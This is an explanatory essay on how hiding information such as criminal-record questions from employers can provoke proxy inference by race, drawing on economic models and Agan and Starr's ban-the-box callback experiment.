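# Hiding Information from Decision Makers and the Proxy Inference It Provokes

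## Why does hiding a fact lead people to guess at it?

Lawmakers, employers and engineers often hide a fact from a decision maker to keep it from affecting the decision. For example, an employer leaves a question off its application form, or a programmer deletes the column that records race. But a decision maker who cared about the fact before it was hidden will usually still care about it, and may guess at it from the information that remains. The guess then affects everyone with the traits it is based on, including people it is wrong about.

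Ban the box, a family of American hiring rules, is a simple example of the problem. The box is the job application question about criminal convictions. The rules remove it from the form and make employers wait until later in the hiring process to check records. Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), which reports an experiment with about 15,000 fictitious applications, describes two of these laws. New Jersey's, which took effect in March 2015, allowed the check any time after the first interview, and New York City's, which took effect that October, allowed it after a conditional job offer. By 2023 thirty-seven states and the federal government had some version of the policy, according to CSG Justice Center (2023), a research organisation that serves state governments. Many versions cover only public jobs. NELP, an advocacy group that campaigns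 for the laws, counted fifteen states that applied them to private employers in about 2021.

The rules on how employers may use arrest and conviction records are still changing. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, rescinded its 2012 guidance on the subject. Three weeks earlier New York City had adopted new rules under its own law, as the law firm Littler reported in *New York City Commission on Human Rights Adopts Final Rules Implementing Amendments* (2026).

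Supporters see ban the box partly as a way to reduce unemployment among black men. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black people in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. A record makes it much harder to find work, so a policy that helps people with records should help black men most. Another reason for the delay is that employers may find it harder to reject someone after meeting them. In *The Movement for Fair Chance Hiring*, NELP also asks employers to weigh each record against the particular job, and concedes that no single policy will end these applicants' difficulties.

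The economist Jennifer Doleac argues in *Does "Ban the Box" Do More Harm Than Good?* that employers avoid people with criminal records because they expect them to be less reliable on average. Removing the question about records from application forms, she says, doesn't change that expectation, so employers will guess who has a record from other traits that correlate with having one. Those traits include race and sex, so the guessing hurts black and Hispanic men with clean records.

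### Proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A proxy is a visible feature that carries information about a hidden one, as a postcode does about race. Proxy inference means guessing a hidden fact from proxies and acting on the guess. Under ban-the-box rules, the hidden trait is the criminal record, which employers care about but aren't shown, and race is a group label that can serve as a proxy for it.

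A complication in Doleac's account is that the criminal record was already a proxy. Employers can't tell from an application form whether someone is honest, so they treat a conviction as a rough sign of dishonesty. This was always unfair to people with convictions who would have made good employees. Ban the box removes this proxy but leaves less accurate ones in place.

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat groups differently. Taste-based discrimination is treating a group worse out of dislike, whatever the employer believes about its members' quality. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) traces the idea to a 1957 model by Gary Becker, in which employers dislike hiring black workers even when they are as productive as white ones. Statistical discrimination is treating individuals according to beliefs about their group's average.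 In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, the employer has no feelings about the group, but sees only an imperfect sign of each worker's productivity and so also uses group membership to estimate it. Discrimination based on such beliefs is statistical whether they are accurate or badly wrong.

*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that statistical discrimination may shrink or disappear when the decision maker gets better information about the individual. Ban the box withholds such information, which pushes toward more statistical discrimination. An employer who simply dislikes black applicants, by contrast, has no need to guess at their records and will reject them with or without the box.

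American employment law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as race and sex, and an accurate prediction about the group is no defence. Agan and Starr cite a 1978 Supreme Court case that an employer lost even though it had based its pension plan's terms on the correct prediction that women live longer than men. An employer who responds to ban the box by using race to guess who has a criminal record is therefore breaking the law, though regulators find this very hard to catch.

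### What can be hidden

Ban the box hides a trait but leaves the group label visible, whereas many other reforms hide the label. Blinding removes names and other identity markers before an evaluator sees a file, and fairness through unawareness leaves protected attributes out of an algorithm's inputs in the hope of making it fair. Other features may then stand in for race. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, cites a 2025 lawsuit against the radio company Sirius XM, which alleges that the company's screening software disproportionately excluded black applicants by relying on their schools, job histories and postcodes. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* includes a prior arrest among the variables that critics regard as proxies for race, which is the reverse of the inference under ban the box, where race stands in for a criminal record.

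People who have agreed to hide a label sometimes reconstruct it because they want to discriminate. Lenders who refused to serve black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, used location to discriminate covertly by race when they could not do so openly. Predictive software can reconstruct a label without anyone intending to discriminate. If the label helps to predict the outcome, and nothing else in the data captures the same information more directly, a program that searches for correlations will tend to find substitutes for it.

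Lawyers call this proxy discrimination, a narrower term than disparate impact. A rule has a disparate impact if it affects groups unequally, whether or not it mentions them. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reserve "proxy discrimination" for cases where the rule is useful to the decision maker at least partly because of that unequal effect. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership is a proxy for genes because members are more likely to come from families with those cancers. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though black customers pay more. The test is whether the visible feature still predicts anything once the hidden fact is added to the model. Membership would stop predicting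 claims if the insurer knew each customer's genes, but not if it knew only their race.

Developers also withhold context from AI models. A language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, may receive a question without any information about who is asking or what the answer is for. The wording may still reveal this, and the model's answer may change accordingly. The missing fact here is about the situation and need not involve an applicant or a protected group.

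### An invented example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the same employer, and their forms are identical apart from the group label and the criminal-record box. In group A, 25 people have a record, and in group B, 6 do. The employer turns away anyone with a known record, so with the box on the form it interviews 75 people from A and 94 from B.

If the box is removed, then as far as the employer can tell, every applicant from A has a 25% chance of having a record and every applicant from B has a 6% chance. The employer's decision then depends on how much risk they will accept.

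| Employer | Interviews in A | Interviews in B | Interviewees with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the box | 75 | 94 | 0 |
| No box, tolerates a 20% risk | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| No box, tolerates a 30% risk | 100 | 100 | 31 |

The same reform costs group A 75 interviews at the stricter firm and gains it 25 at the more lenient one.

An employer's tolerance depends on what it gains and loses from interviews. Suppose it gains 1 from interviewing someone without a record and loses *c* from interviewing someone with one. If the chance of a record is *p*, the interview is worth holding when (1 − *p*) is greater than *pc*, or equivalently when *p* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). A loss of 4 gives a tolerance of 20%, and a loss of about 2.3 gives 30%.

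Removing the box helps some members of group A and hurts others. At the strict firm, the 75 without records lose their interviews, while the 25 with records lose nothing because the firm was already rejecting them. The six people in B with records benefit. At the lenient firm, the 25 gain interviews and nothing changes for the 75. In this set-up, removing the box never helps the members of A who have no record. Agan and Starr suggest that it may even hurt some of those who do. A man with one minor conviction might prefer to disclose it if the employer would otherwise assume something worse.

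The lenient firm's result also assumes that it has time to interview everyone. If it has only 100 interview slots and fills them with the safest applicants first, all 100 go to group B without the box. With the box, and a random draw among the 169 applicants without records, group A would get about 44 of the slots.

A later record check should make employers more willing to take a risk, since they will normally find out about a conviction before the person starts work. A wrong guess then leads to a wasted interview, and perhaps a withdrawn offer, instead of an employee they did not want, so *c* in the formula falls and tolerance rises. If the strict firm's loss drops from 4 to 2, it will accept a risk of 33% and interview group A. If the loss drops only to 3.5, the tolerance is 22% and group A still gets no interviews. Agan and Starr make the same point without the arithmetic when they say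 that the theory of statistical discrimination only requires the missing information to be costly to obtain. Presumably employers have more reason to guess when the check has to wait for a conditional offer than when it comes straight after the first interview, because they will have spent more time on the candidate by then.

The example's 25% and 6% come from national felony estimates, which a real employer should not rely on because it can see more than race. Among men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree, Agan and Starr calculate from a fairly small national survey, 29.4% of black men and 24.7% of white men had a criminal conviction. On those figures, an employer would treat the two groups differently only if its limit fell between the two rates. With a 20% limit it would turn both groups away, and with a 30% limit it would interview both. For an employer that cared only about guessing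 correctly, the same survey contains a much better proxy than race, the GED, a certificate that substitutes for a high-school diploma. Of the young men who held a GED, 43% had a conviction by 25, compared with 18% of those with the diploma.

### What counts as a backfire

When people say a reform like this backfired, they may mean that the gap between groups grew, that people without the hidden trait ended up worse off, or that decisions got worse overall. All three happen at the strict firm. The gap in interview rates grows from 19 percentage points to 100, the 75 end up worse off, and the firm passes over 75 suitable people while interviewing six it would have refused.

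At the lenient firm, the gap closes and nobody loses an interview, but the firm wastes 31 interviews by its own standards. Whether its decisions are worse depends on whether rejecting everyone with a record was sensible, which supporters of the reform dispute.

People without records can also lose when the employer doesn't guess who has one. Suppose an employer with 100 interview slots obeys the law and ignores the group label. With the box, an applicant without a record has a 59% chance of an interview. Without it, the employer draws from all 200 applicants, so the chance falls to 50% in both groups. The gap between A and B disappears, but applicants without records lose because they face more competition, rather than because of proxy inference.

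The gap between black and white applicants can also grow without black applicants doing any worse. Agan and Starr describe employers who reject marginal candidates either for being black or for having a criminal record. When records are hidden, these employers stop rejecting marginal white applicants with convictions but still reject marginal black applicants.

Discrimination between similar people and inequality between groups can move in opposite directions. Suppose that nine employers in ten are like the lenient firm and one is like the strict firm. Before the reform, every firm interviewed applicants with no record, whichever group they came from. Afterwards, an applicant from A with no record gets an interview at nine firms in ten, while an equivalent applicant from B still gets one at all ten. But group A's overall interview rate has risen from 75% to 90%, because its members with records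 now get interviews at the lenient firms, and its gap with group B has shrunk from 19 points to 10. A researcher who sent out matched pairs of applications would correctly report that discrimination had risen, while one who compared the two groups' overall interview rates would correctly report that inequality had fallen.

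## When does theory predict that hiding information will help or harm?

The employer in the invented example either knew whether an applicant had a record or knew nothing beyond their group's average. Most real employers are somewhere in between, because a résumé, test or interview tells them something about each person. Phelps's 1972 model gives a formula for how heavily they should then lean on the group average. In the notation of Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, slightly simplified, it is:

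estimated quality = (1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × individual signal

The signal might be a test score. Its reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than error. The employer can ignore the group if *r* is 1, but has only the group average to go on if *r* is 0.

Suppose group A averages 40, group B averages 50, and one applicant from each scores 60.

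| Reliability of the signal | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 52 | 8 |

When two people from different groups have the same score, the gap between a decision maker's estimates of them equals (1 − *r*) times the difference between the group averages, where *r* is the reliability of the score. Hiding information about individuals lowers *r*, which widens the gap. This is the core of the economic case against ban the box.

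Both applicants in the table lose from the lower reliability, the one from A by 12 points and the one from B by 6. For applicants who scored 30, the estimate would rise from 32 to 38 in A and from 34 to 46 in B. Less information moves each person's estimate closer to their group's average, which helps people who scored below that average and hurts those who scored above it, especially strong members of the lower-average group.

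The average estimate in each group stays the same, at 40 and 50, so if pay follows the estimates, each group earns what it produces on average. For this reason Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model shows economic discrimination. They would look for the cause of the unequal averages in schooling and other disadvantages before people start work. They concede that, at every level of ability, a black worker in the model would still earn less than a white worker.

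Averages protect a group much less when the employer hires by a cut-off. Suppose it hires anyone it estimates at 50 or more. An applicant from A then needs a score of 52.5 at a reliability of 0.8 and 90 at a reliability of 0.2, while an applicant from B needs 50 in both cases. The result reverses with a cut-off of 30. An applicant from A needs 27.5 at the higher reliability, but even a score of zero is enough at the lower one. So hiding information tends to harm a group whose average is below the cut-off and help one whose average is above it.

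Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which the two groups are equally able. A test measures white applicants perfectly and reveals nothing about black applicants, and the employer hires only people it expects to be better than average. The employer therefore hires half the white applicants and none of the black applicants, although it has no preference between the groups.

Aigner and Cain also consider employers who dislike uncertainty and therefore offer less to people they find hard to judge. The discount is proportional to (1 − *r*), so hiding information would lower pay even for a group with the same average ability as everyone else. But they doubt that this effect is large, because big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the employers who mind risk least will bid up the wages of anyone the others undervalue.

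If the employer can't see the group label, it might use the overall average of 45 for everyone. The two applicants who scored 60 would then get the same estimate, either 57 or 48. But hiding the label does not fully remove the disadvantage. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) reports that predictive uncertainty often makes people from lower-average groups more likely to be rejected than equally able people from other groups, even when the data omit demographic variables.

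### When employers are wrong about a group

The formula uses the employer's beliefs about group averages, whether or not they are accurate. If group A averages 40 but the employer believes it averages 30, the employer underrates each member by 2 points when reliability is 0.8 and by 8 points when it is 0.2.

Aigner and Cain thought competition would drive out employers who kept making such mistakes. A literature review in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* found that fewer than 7% of empirical economics papers on discrimination consider inaccurate beliefs. Researchers who don't consider them will mistake discrimination caused by inaccurate beliefs for taste-based discrimination.

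*Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of giving employers better information. The information helps them match workers to tasks, and it corrects their beliefs about the group. In the paper's main example, a firm has a demanding task and an easier one. A skilled worker produces 1 in the demanding task and 0.75 in the easier one, while an unskilled worker produces 0 and 0.25. Three-quarters of the workers are skilled, but the firm thinks only a quarter are.

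If the firm can't tell the workers apart, it gives them all the easier task and pays each 0.375, the output it expects from each worker. If it can, it moves the skilled workers to the demanding task, and average pay rises to 0.8125. Of the increase, 0.25 comes from the corrected belief and about 0.19 from the better matching. Hiding the workers' skills would undo both gains and cut their average pay by more than half.

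If the mistake is reversed, the firm thinks three-quarters of workers are skilled when only a quarter are. Without information, it gives everyone the demanding task and pays them 0.75. With information, average pay falls to about 0.44. Matching still improves by the same amount, but correcting the firm's belief lowers average pay by 0.5. An overrated group can therefore gain when employers know less about its members. An underrated group loses, as long as skilled workers are better at every task and better signals indicate higher skill.

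Escudé and colleagues prove that more information narrows the pay gap between an overrated group and an equally skilled underrated one when the added information is too slight to alter who does which task, or when it reveals almost everything about each worker. Between those extremes, more information can widen the gap. In one of their examples, where the best worker is worth 4, the gap is 1.49 when a test is right 69% of the time, 1.58 when it is right 80% of the time, and zero when it is always right. Over the range where the gap grows, the better test makes the firm more confident in the overrated workers it has already chosen for a high-stakes task, but the firm doesn't yet trust anyone from the underrated group with that task. Making the test slightly worse in that range would bring the two groups' pay closer together.

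### When employers are inconsistent

Csaszar, Jue-Rajasingh and Jensen (2022) argue in *When Less Is More* that even an employer with accurate beliefs may predict better without the group label. Their decision maker sees a trait such as race or sex, which doesn't affect performance but correlates with something that does, such as programming ability. Someone who gave the trait exactly the right weight every time would gain from using it. But people weigh the same fact differently from one applicant to the next, depending on things like their mood (Rice Business, *Discrimination Isn’t Just Unethical — It’s Inefficient*). Csaszar and colleagues find that even a little inconsistency can make predictions less accurate with group membership than without it.

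With the earlier numbers, an employer who uses 45 as the average for everyone misses the best estimate by only 1 point when reliability is 0.8 and by 4 points when it is 0.2. An employer who uses the label but whose adjustment is typically off by more than that would do better to ignore it. The argument for ignoring group membership is therefore strongest when the rest of the file is informative. Hiding other facts weakens the argument because the label then adds more information.

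The argument is weaker when an algorithm makes the prediction, because software applies the same weights every time. Rice Business acknowledges this but warns that the data behind such systems are often biased.

### When workers respond to the rule

In the models so far, applicants' skills are fixed before the employer evaluates them, but in Patty and Penn's *Ban The Box?* (2022), workers decide whether to acquire skills. The two groups are people with felony convictions and everyone else, so the label hidden from the employer is the record itself. Patty and Penn call the share of a group that can afford to train the group's potential, and assume it is lower for people with records.

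After the workers have decided, the employer sees a test result for each applicant. It may be a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear. The employer hires everyone with a clear pass and nobody with a clear fail, so its only real decision is about the unclear results. Let *w* be the wage, *B* the value of a qualified worker, *f* the chance that the test exposes an unqualified worker, and *s* the chance that it confirms a qualified one. If everyone who can afford training takes it, hiring on an unclear result pays when the group's potential is at least

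*w*(1 − *f*) / [*B*(1 − *s*) + *w*(*s* − *f*)]

A ban matters only if this threshold lies between the two groups' potentials. Otherwise, the employer already treats unclear results from both groups alike. Under a ban, the employer has to judge unclear results by the average potential of all applicants.

Workers anticipate this decision when choosing whether to train. If the employer hires on unclear results, training raises a worker's chance of a job from 1 − *f* to 1, a gain of *f*. If the employer demands a clear pass, training raises the chance from zero to *s*. Training is worthwhile when the gain multiplied by the wage covers its cost. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how well the test identifies untrained workers (*f*) and trained workers (*s*).

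| The test is good enough to make training pay by | Ban when average potential is above the threshold | Ban when average potential is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the unqualified and confirming the qualified | People with records gain, employer loses | People without records lose, employer loses |
| Confirming the qualified only | People with records gain, employer gains | People without records lose, employer gains |
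| Exposing the unqualified only | People with records gain, employer may gain or lose | People without records lose, employer loses |
| Neither | No effect | No effect |

With the same invented numbers, a ban can help everyone or nobody. Suppose a qualified worker is worth twice the wage and training costs half the wage. The test exposes 80% of unqualified workers but confirms only 20% of qualified ones, which puts the threshold at 20%. Suppose also that 30% of people without records and 18% of people with records can afford training.

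With the box in place, the employer hires people with unclear results only if they have no record, and 44% of people without records get jobs. Nobody with a record trains, because a 20% chance of a clear pass isn't worth the cost, and none of them gets a job.

If half the applicants have records, average potential is 24%. After a ban, the employer hires applicants with unclear results whether or not they have records, so people with records who can afford training now take it, and 34% of them get jobs. For every 1,000 applicants with records, the employer hires 180 qualified workers and 164 unqualified ones. It makes a small profit on a group it used to reject, and people without records do as well as before. If the box had stayed, the employer could not have achieved this by promising to hire people with records on unclear results, because once it saw a record and an unclear result, it would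 have been better off breaking the promise.

If nine applicants in ten have records, average potential is 19.2%, just below the threshold. The employer then demands a clear pass from everyone, so training is no longer worthwhile, and nobody trains or gets a job. Under the ban, people without records lose all their jobs, the employer loses all its profit, and people with records gain nothing.

An employer can also gain at workers' expense. Suppose instead that the test confirms 80% of qualified workers and exposes only 20% of unqualified ones, and that 90% of people without records and 60% of people with them can afford training. The threshold is now 80%. With the box, the employer hires only half of the people without records whose results are unclear, since if it hired them all they would stop training. About 80% of the group get jobs. If the groups are the same size, a ban makes the employer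 demand a clear pass from everyone. More people without records train but only 72% get jobs, and the employer's profit from them rises by an eighth. (Patty and Penn's Proposition 2, as printed, has the two sides' preferences the other way round, but its proof and their diagram give this result.)

Patty and Penn suggest applying the model to race by running it separately for each racial group. Because felony convictions are more common among black people, average potential will be lower among black applicants even if potential depends only on whether an applicant has a record. If an employer uses race in its guesses and its threshold falls between the two averages, the same ban will hurt black applicants without records and help applicants of other races with records.

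Patty and Penn simplify their model by fixing the wage and assuming that, where expectations could settle in more than one way, they settle on the outcome both sides prefer. The employer also considers only one worker at a time. They expect that if applicants competed for a job, people without records would always do better with the box.

### When a regulator chooses the inputs

A law that hides information from a decision maker still leaves the decision to them. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, study a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs and a bank or hospital that writes the algorithm. The bank or hospital cares only about accuracy, while the regulator may also care about how evenly the errors fall on two groups. Regulators may weigh accuracy and fairness differently, but all of them welcome a change that lowers both groups' error rates and narrows the gap between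 those rates.

Besides banning an input, the regulator can add random noise to it or coarsen it by reporting it in broader categories. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley reported law school applicants' admission test scores as ranges instead of exact numbers.

Coarsening can work where a ban would backfire. The strict firm in the 100-applicant example interviewed 75 people from group A when the form had the box and none when it didn't. Suppose the form asked only about serious convictions, and 10 of the 25 people with records had one. Of the other 90 people, 15 would have a record, or about 17%. That is within the firm's limit of 20%, so it would interview all 90.

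Liang and colleagues show that a regulator who controls only an algorithm's inputs can have almost as much power as one who controls the algorithm itself. The regulator can achieve any pair of error rates that the data allow, provided that the algorithm's owner does at least as well as it would with no data. For instance, the regulator could reduce each file to a recommendation, which the owner would follow as long as doing so was better than having no information.

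Whether the regulator should ever ban an input outright depends on a property called group balance. The inputs are strictly group-balanced if, under the algorithm that is best for each group, that group has a lower error rate than the other. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate under both algorithms.

How often people change address could be a balanced input for a lender. Frequent moves may mean new opportunities and good credit among richer borrowers but evictions among poorer ones, so a rule that suits one group would fail the other. A test that is right for three-quarters of one group and two-thirds of the other is skewed, because the same rule is best for both groups but always works better for the first.

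By Proposition 4, banning group identity as an input makes every regulator worse off if and only if the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced. The "only if" part assumes that the owner would prefer either group's best algorithm to having no information. With skewed inputs, some regulators lose nothing from the ban.

This is a weaker argument than it may sound for showing decision makers people's race or sex. The regulator in the proposition decides how to use the label, and may use it only to adjust the other inputs. Liang and colleagues point out that withholding the label may still be better if the only alternative is handing it over in full.

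Proposition 5 covers bans on another input, such as a test, when group identity is available. The result depends on whether the test is "decision-relevant" for a group, meaning that different test results would call for different decisions about some members who otherwise look alike. If the existing inputs, including identity, are skewed, banning the test makes every regulator worse off if and only if the test is decision-relevant for the group with the higher error rate. If they are balanced, the test has to be decision-relevant for both groups. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) summarise their results on bans more simply, saying that banning group identity or another informative input is a mistake when inputs are not group-skewed.

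Their Example 13 shows how much it can matter whether a decision maker can see group identity. Half of the applicants in each of two groups, red and blue, are qualified. The only evidence is a test that is always right about red applicants and right about 60% of blue ones.

| What the regulator does | Red error rate | Blue error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans the test | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Allows the test in full | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
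| Uses identity to add noise to red results | 40% | 40% | 0 |

If a regulator puts equal error rates first and can't use group identity, its best choice is to ban the test, even though that makes decisions worse for both groups. Coarsening the result or adding the same noise for everyone doesn't help, because any information that gets through is more accurate for red applicants. If the regulator can use group identity, it can reverse 40% of the red results and leave the blue ones alone. The algorithm then receives results that are right 60% of the time for everyone, and doesn't need the group label. Both groups do better than under the ban.

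Most people would probably object to either policy. Compared with using the test in full, adding the noise hurts red applicants and doesn't help blue ones. But some people do accept this kind of trade. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal split of money that left everyone with less. There is also a legal problem, since two people with the same true result could get different decisions because of their group, even though the algorithm doesn't see group membership.

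### What the models imply for the evidence

If employers reason as Phelps supposed, hiding criminal records should widen the racial gap in callbacks between otherwise identical applicants, especially where the rest of the application reveals little. The gap should widen most among employers who believe, rightly or wrongly, that conviction rates differ greatly by race. An employer who thinks the rates are equal would have no reason to start treating the groups differently. Researchers could test this prediction by asking employers what they believe.

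If Csaszar and colleagues are right about inconsistency, hiding race or sex should improve the predictions of people who judge similar applicants erratically, and do less for those who follow a fixed scoring rule.

Patty and Penn's model also predicts effects on training, which a study of callbacks would miss. It predicts that more people with records will train where a ban leads employers to take chances on unclear applications. In occupations where most applicants have records, a ban could instead discourage training and reduce hiring. Patty and Penn expect little effect on people with short work histories, because employers may learn too little about them to make training worthwhile. That would limit the effect of ban the box, since people with felony convictions tend to get their first one before they are 25.

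The model also implies that employers should be most eager to drop the question for jobs whose skills are easy to confirm, such as knowledge of a programming language. Yet Patty and Penn name Starbucks, Target and Walmart as companies that adopted the policy voluntarily, and all three mostly hire for entry-level work. The model can explain their choice, because the low wages in such jobs make an employer more likely to gain from a ban, but public relations seems at least as likely an explanation.

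For colleges, Liang and colleagues predict that those which may not consider race will have more reason to stop using admissions tests.

Escudé and colleagues warn that in experiments with fictitious applicants, the researcher's choice of how good the applications are may determine whether extra information appears to narrow or widen the gap between groups. With the averages of 40 and 50 used above, a cut-off of 50 and a reliability of 0.2, the employer would reply only to group B if the applications scored 60. If they scored 95, the employer would reply to both groups and the researcher would find no discrimination.

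## Did employers discriminate more by race once criminal records were hidden?

In 2015 and early 2016, Agan and Starr submitted thousands of applications from fictitious young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City. They applied shortly before each place's "ban the box" law stopped employers from asking about convictions on job applications, and again a few months later, to see whether employers then treated black and white applicants more differently.

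The applicants were all about 21 or 22, and had spent about two years in fast food or convenience stores and another year and a half in manual labour. Most of the jobs they applied for were crew positions in restaurants and shops. Each store was to receive two applications before the law and two after it. In each pair, one man had a distinctively black name, with a first name such as Terrell or Jamal, and the other had a distinctively white one, with a first name such as Cody or Scott. The names came from New Jersey birth records, in which 97% of people whose first name and surname were both on the list of black names were black, and 92% of those with both names on the list of white names were white.

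Agan and Starr also gave half the men, chosen at random, a felony conviction for a minor drug or property offence. Employers learned of the conviction only if their application form asked. Half the men had a GED instead of a high-school diploma, and half had a gap of about a year between jobs, because employers might take either as a hint of a criminal record. A callback was any voicemail or email within eight weeks that asked the man to get in touch or come to an interview. Of the 14,640 applications in the analysis, 11.7% got a callback.

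Only 37% of the applications sent before the laws had the box, though earlier research had found rates as high as 80%. Agan and Starr suggest that the campaign had already led national chains to drop the question even where no law required it (published article, excerpted in Autor's 2025 lecture slides *Crime, policy, and prejudice*). After the laws, fewer than 4% of applications had the box, so most employers complied.

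A criminal record mattered a great deal to employers that asked about it on the application form. Before the laws, they called back 13.6% of men without a conviction and 8.5% of men with one. But their callback rates barely differed by race, at 11.1% for white applicants and 10.9% for black applicants. Employers that didn't ask called back 12.5% of white applicants and 9.4% of black applicants.

The racial gap appeared only where employers couldn't see records, as we'd expect if they were using race as a proxy for a criminal record. But chains that ask about convictions may differ from other chains in unrelated ways, so Agan and Starr also looked at what changed when the laws took effect.

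### The triple difference

Their main estimate compares the firms that dropped the question (the affected firms) with those whose forms did not change.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White callback rate, affected firms | 11.3% | 15.0% | +3.7 points |
| Black callback rate, affected firms | 10.5% | 11.0% | +0.5 points |
| Racial gap, affected firms | 0.8 points | 4.0 points | +3.2 points |
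| Racial gap, unaffected firms | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | −0.5 points |

Subtracting the black callback rate from the white one removes anything that affected all applicants equally, such as a busy hiring season. Subtracting the gap before the law from the gap after it removes any lasting preference those firms had. The gap might still have grown for some reason unrelated to the law, so the final step subtracts the change at unaffected firms: 3.2 − (−0.5) = 3.7 percentage points. (The rise in white callbacks at affected firms is also 3.7 points, but that is a coincidence.)

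The standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 7.2. Versions of the analysis that adjust for differences between chains, or use only the stores that received all four applications, give estimates between 3.6 and 4.1 points. Their p-values are mostly around 0.04, and a few are just above 0.05. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the gap grew, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

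The journal version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2018), reports the result in its better-known form, as percentages. White applicants to these firms received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. The second figure was 45% in the working paper.

The difference seems to depend on whether the figure includes the adjustment for unaffected firms. The 45% comes from the stores that received all four applications and is based on a gap of 4.7 points, which is the 0.7 points before the law plus an adjusted triple difference of 4.0. Slides by Agan (2018), *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, give the published callback rates after the law as 14.8% for white applicants and 10.3% for black applicants, an unadjusted gap of 4.5 points, or 43% to 44% depending on rounding. The working paper's rates for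 all affected firms, 15.0% and 11.0%, would give 36%. All these percentages look large partly because callbacks were rare.

### Who gained and who lost

The August 2016 version of the working paper reports the change in callback rates separately by race and criminal record. Callback rates also rose by 1.3 percentage points at unaffected firms, so Agan and Starr subtract that amount from each group's change.

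| Applicants to affected firms | Before | After | Change | Change minus the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +6.2 | +4.9 |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −1.7 | −3.0 |

White men with records gained the most, and black men without records were the only group that clearly lost. White men without records lost nothing, even though they too could no longer show employers their clean records.

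Half of the applicants of each race had a record, so on these figures the callback rate rose by an average of 2.4 points for white applicants and fell by 0.85 for black applicants. White gains therefore account for about three-quarters of the increase in the gap. The regression on the full sample gives a similar split, with a white gain of 2.7 points and a black loss of 1.0. The regression on stores that received all four applications gives an even split, at 2.0 points each. In both regressions the black loss is smaller than its standard error. The experiment is much stronger evidence that black applicants fell further behind white ones than that the law reduced black applicants' callbacks.

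Emsellem and Avery (2016) argue one of NELP's main objections in *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, that the racial gap in New Jersey grew because white men with records got more callbacks, not because black men got fewer. They are right about New Jersey. At affected firms there, the callback rate rose slightly for black applicants, from about 12% to 12.9%, and rose from about 16% to 20.1% for white applicants. Callbacks across all New Jersey employers were flat, so there is no general rise to subtract from these figures.

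In New York City, the callback rate for black applicants rose from 8.3% to 9.9% across all employers but stayed at about 9.4% at the affected firms. The rate for white applicants at those firms rose from about 8% to 10.8%. So black applicants' losses in the combined figures seem to come from New York. Neither place has enough applications for a reliable estimate on its own.

Emsellem and Avery also say that the experiment found no statistically significant racial gap in New York City, and suggest that a 1977 state law protecting people with records may be the reason. But they cite the average gap over the whole experiment, not the change after the ban. Their explanation also fits poorly with the penalty for having a record. When employers asked about records, men without one got 78% more callbacks than men with one in New York City, compared with 45% more in New Jersey. If the 1977 law were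 protecting people with records, the penalty should have been smaller in New York City.

### Did employers exaggerate the difference in conviction rates?

Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race. In the survey they use, the rates for young black and white men without a college degree differed by less than five percentage points. The fictitious applicants also had similar work histories and neighbourhoods, and the difference between real men with such similar backgrounds should be smaller still.

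A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an employer's callback rate falls in proportion to the chance that the applicant has a record. Knowing that an applicant had a record lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point increase in that chance should lower it by about a quarter of a point. Even the national felony rates of 25% and 6% would produce a gap of only about 1 point. After the law, and adjusting for the general rise in callbacks, the affected firms called back 9.7% of black applicants and 13.7% of white ones, a gap of 4 points. We would expect those rates from an employer who thinks that about 70% of the black applicants have records and almost none of the white ones do.

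This calculation has two problems. First, the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.2 points, is about what accurate beliefs would produce, so chance could just about explain the difference. Second, employers may use a cut-off, as the strict firm did in the invented example. But this would explain the result only if many stores had a cut-off in the narrow range between the survey's rates for the two groups.

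Employers' treatment of the other possible proxies also suggests that they were not calculating carefully. In the same survey, young men with a GED were more than twice as likely to have a conviction as those with a diploma. Yet employers gave the GED almost no weight, and removing the box did not significantly change this. They didn't significantly penalise the year-long employment gap either. The estimated penalty for the gap grew by about 2.5 points after the law, as expected, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

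The GED result is weaker evidence than it first appears. By the same rough calculation, a 25-point difference in conviction rates should lower a GED holder's callback rate by only a little over 1 point, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Still, employers seem to have reacted strongly to race, the weaker proxy for a criminal record, and hardly at all to the GED, the stronger one.

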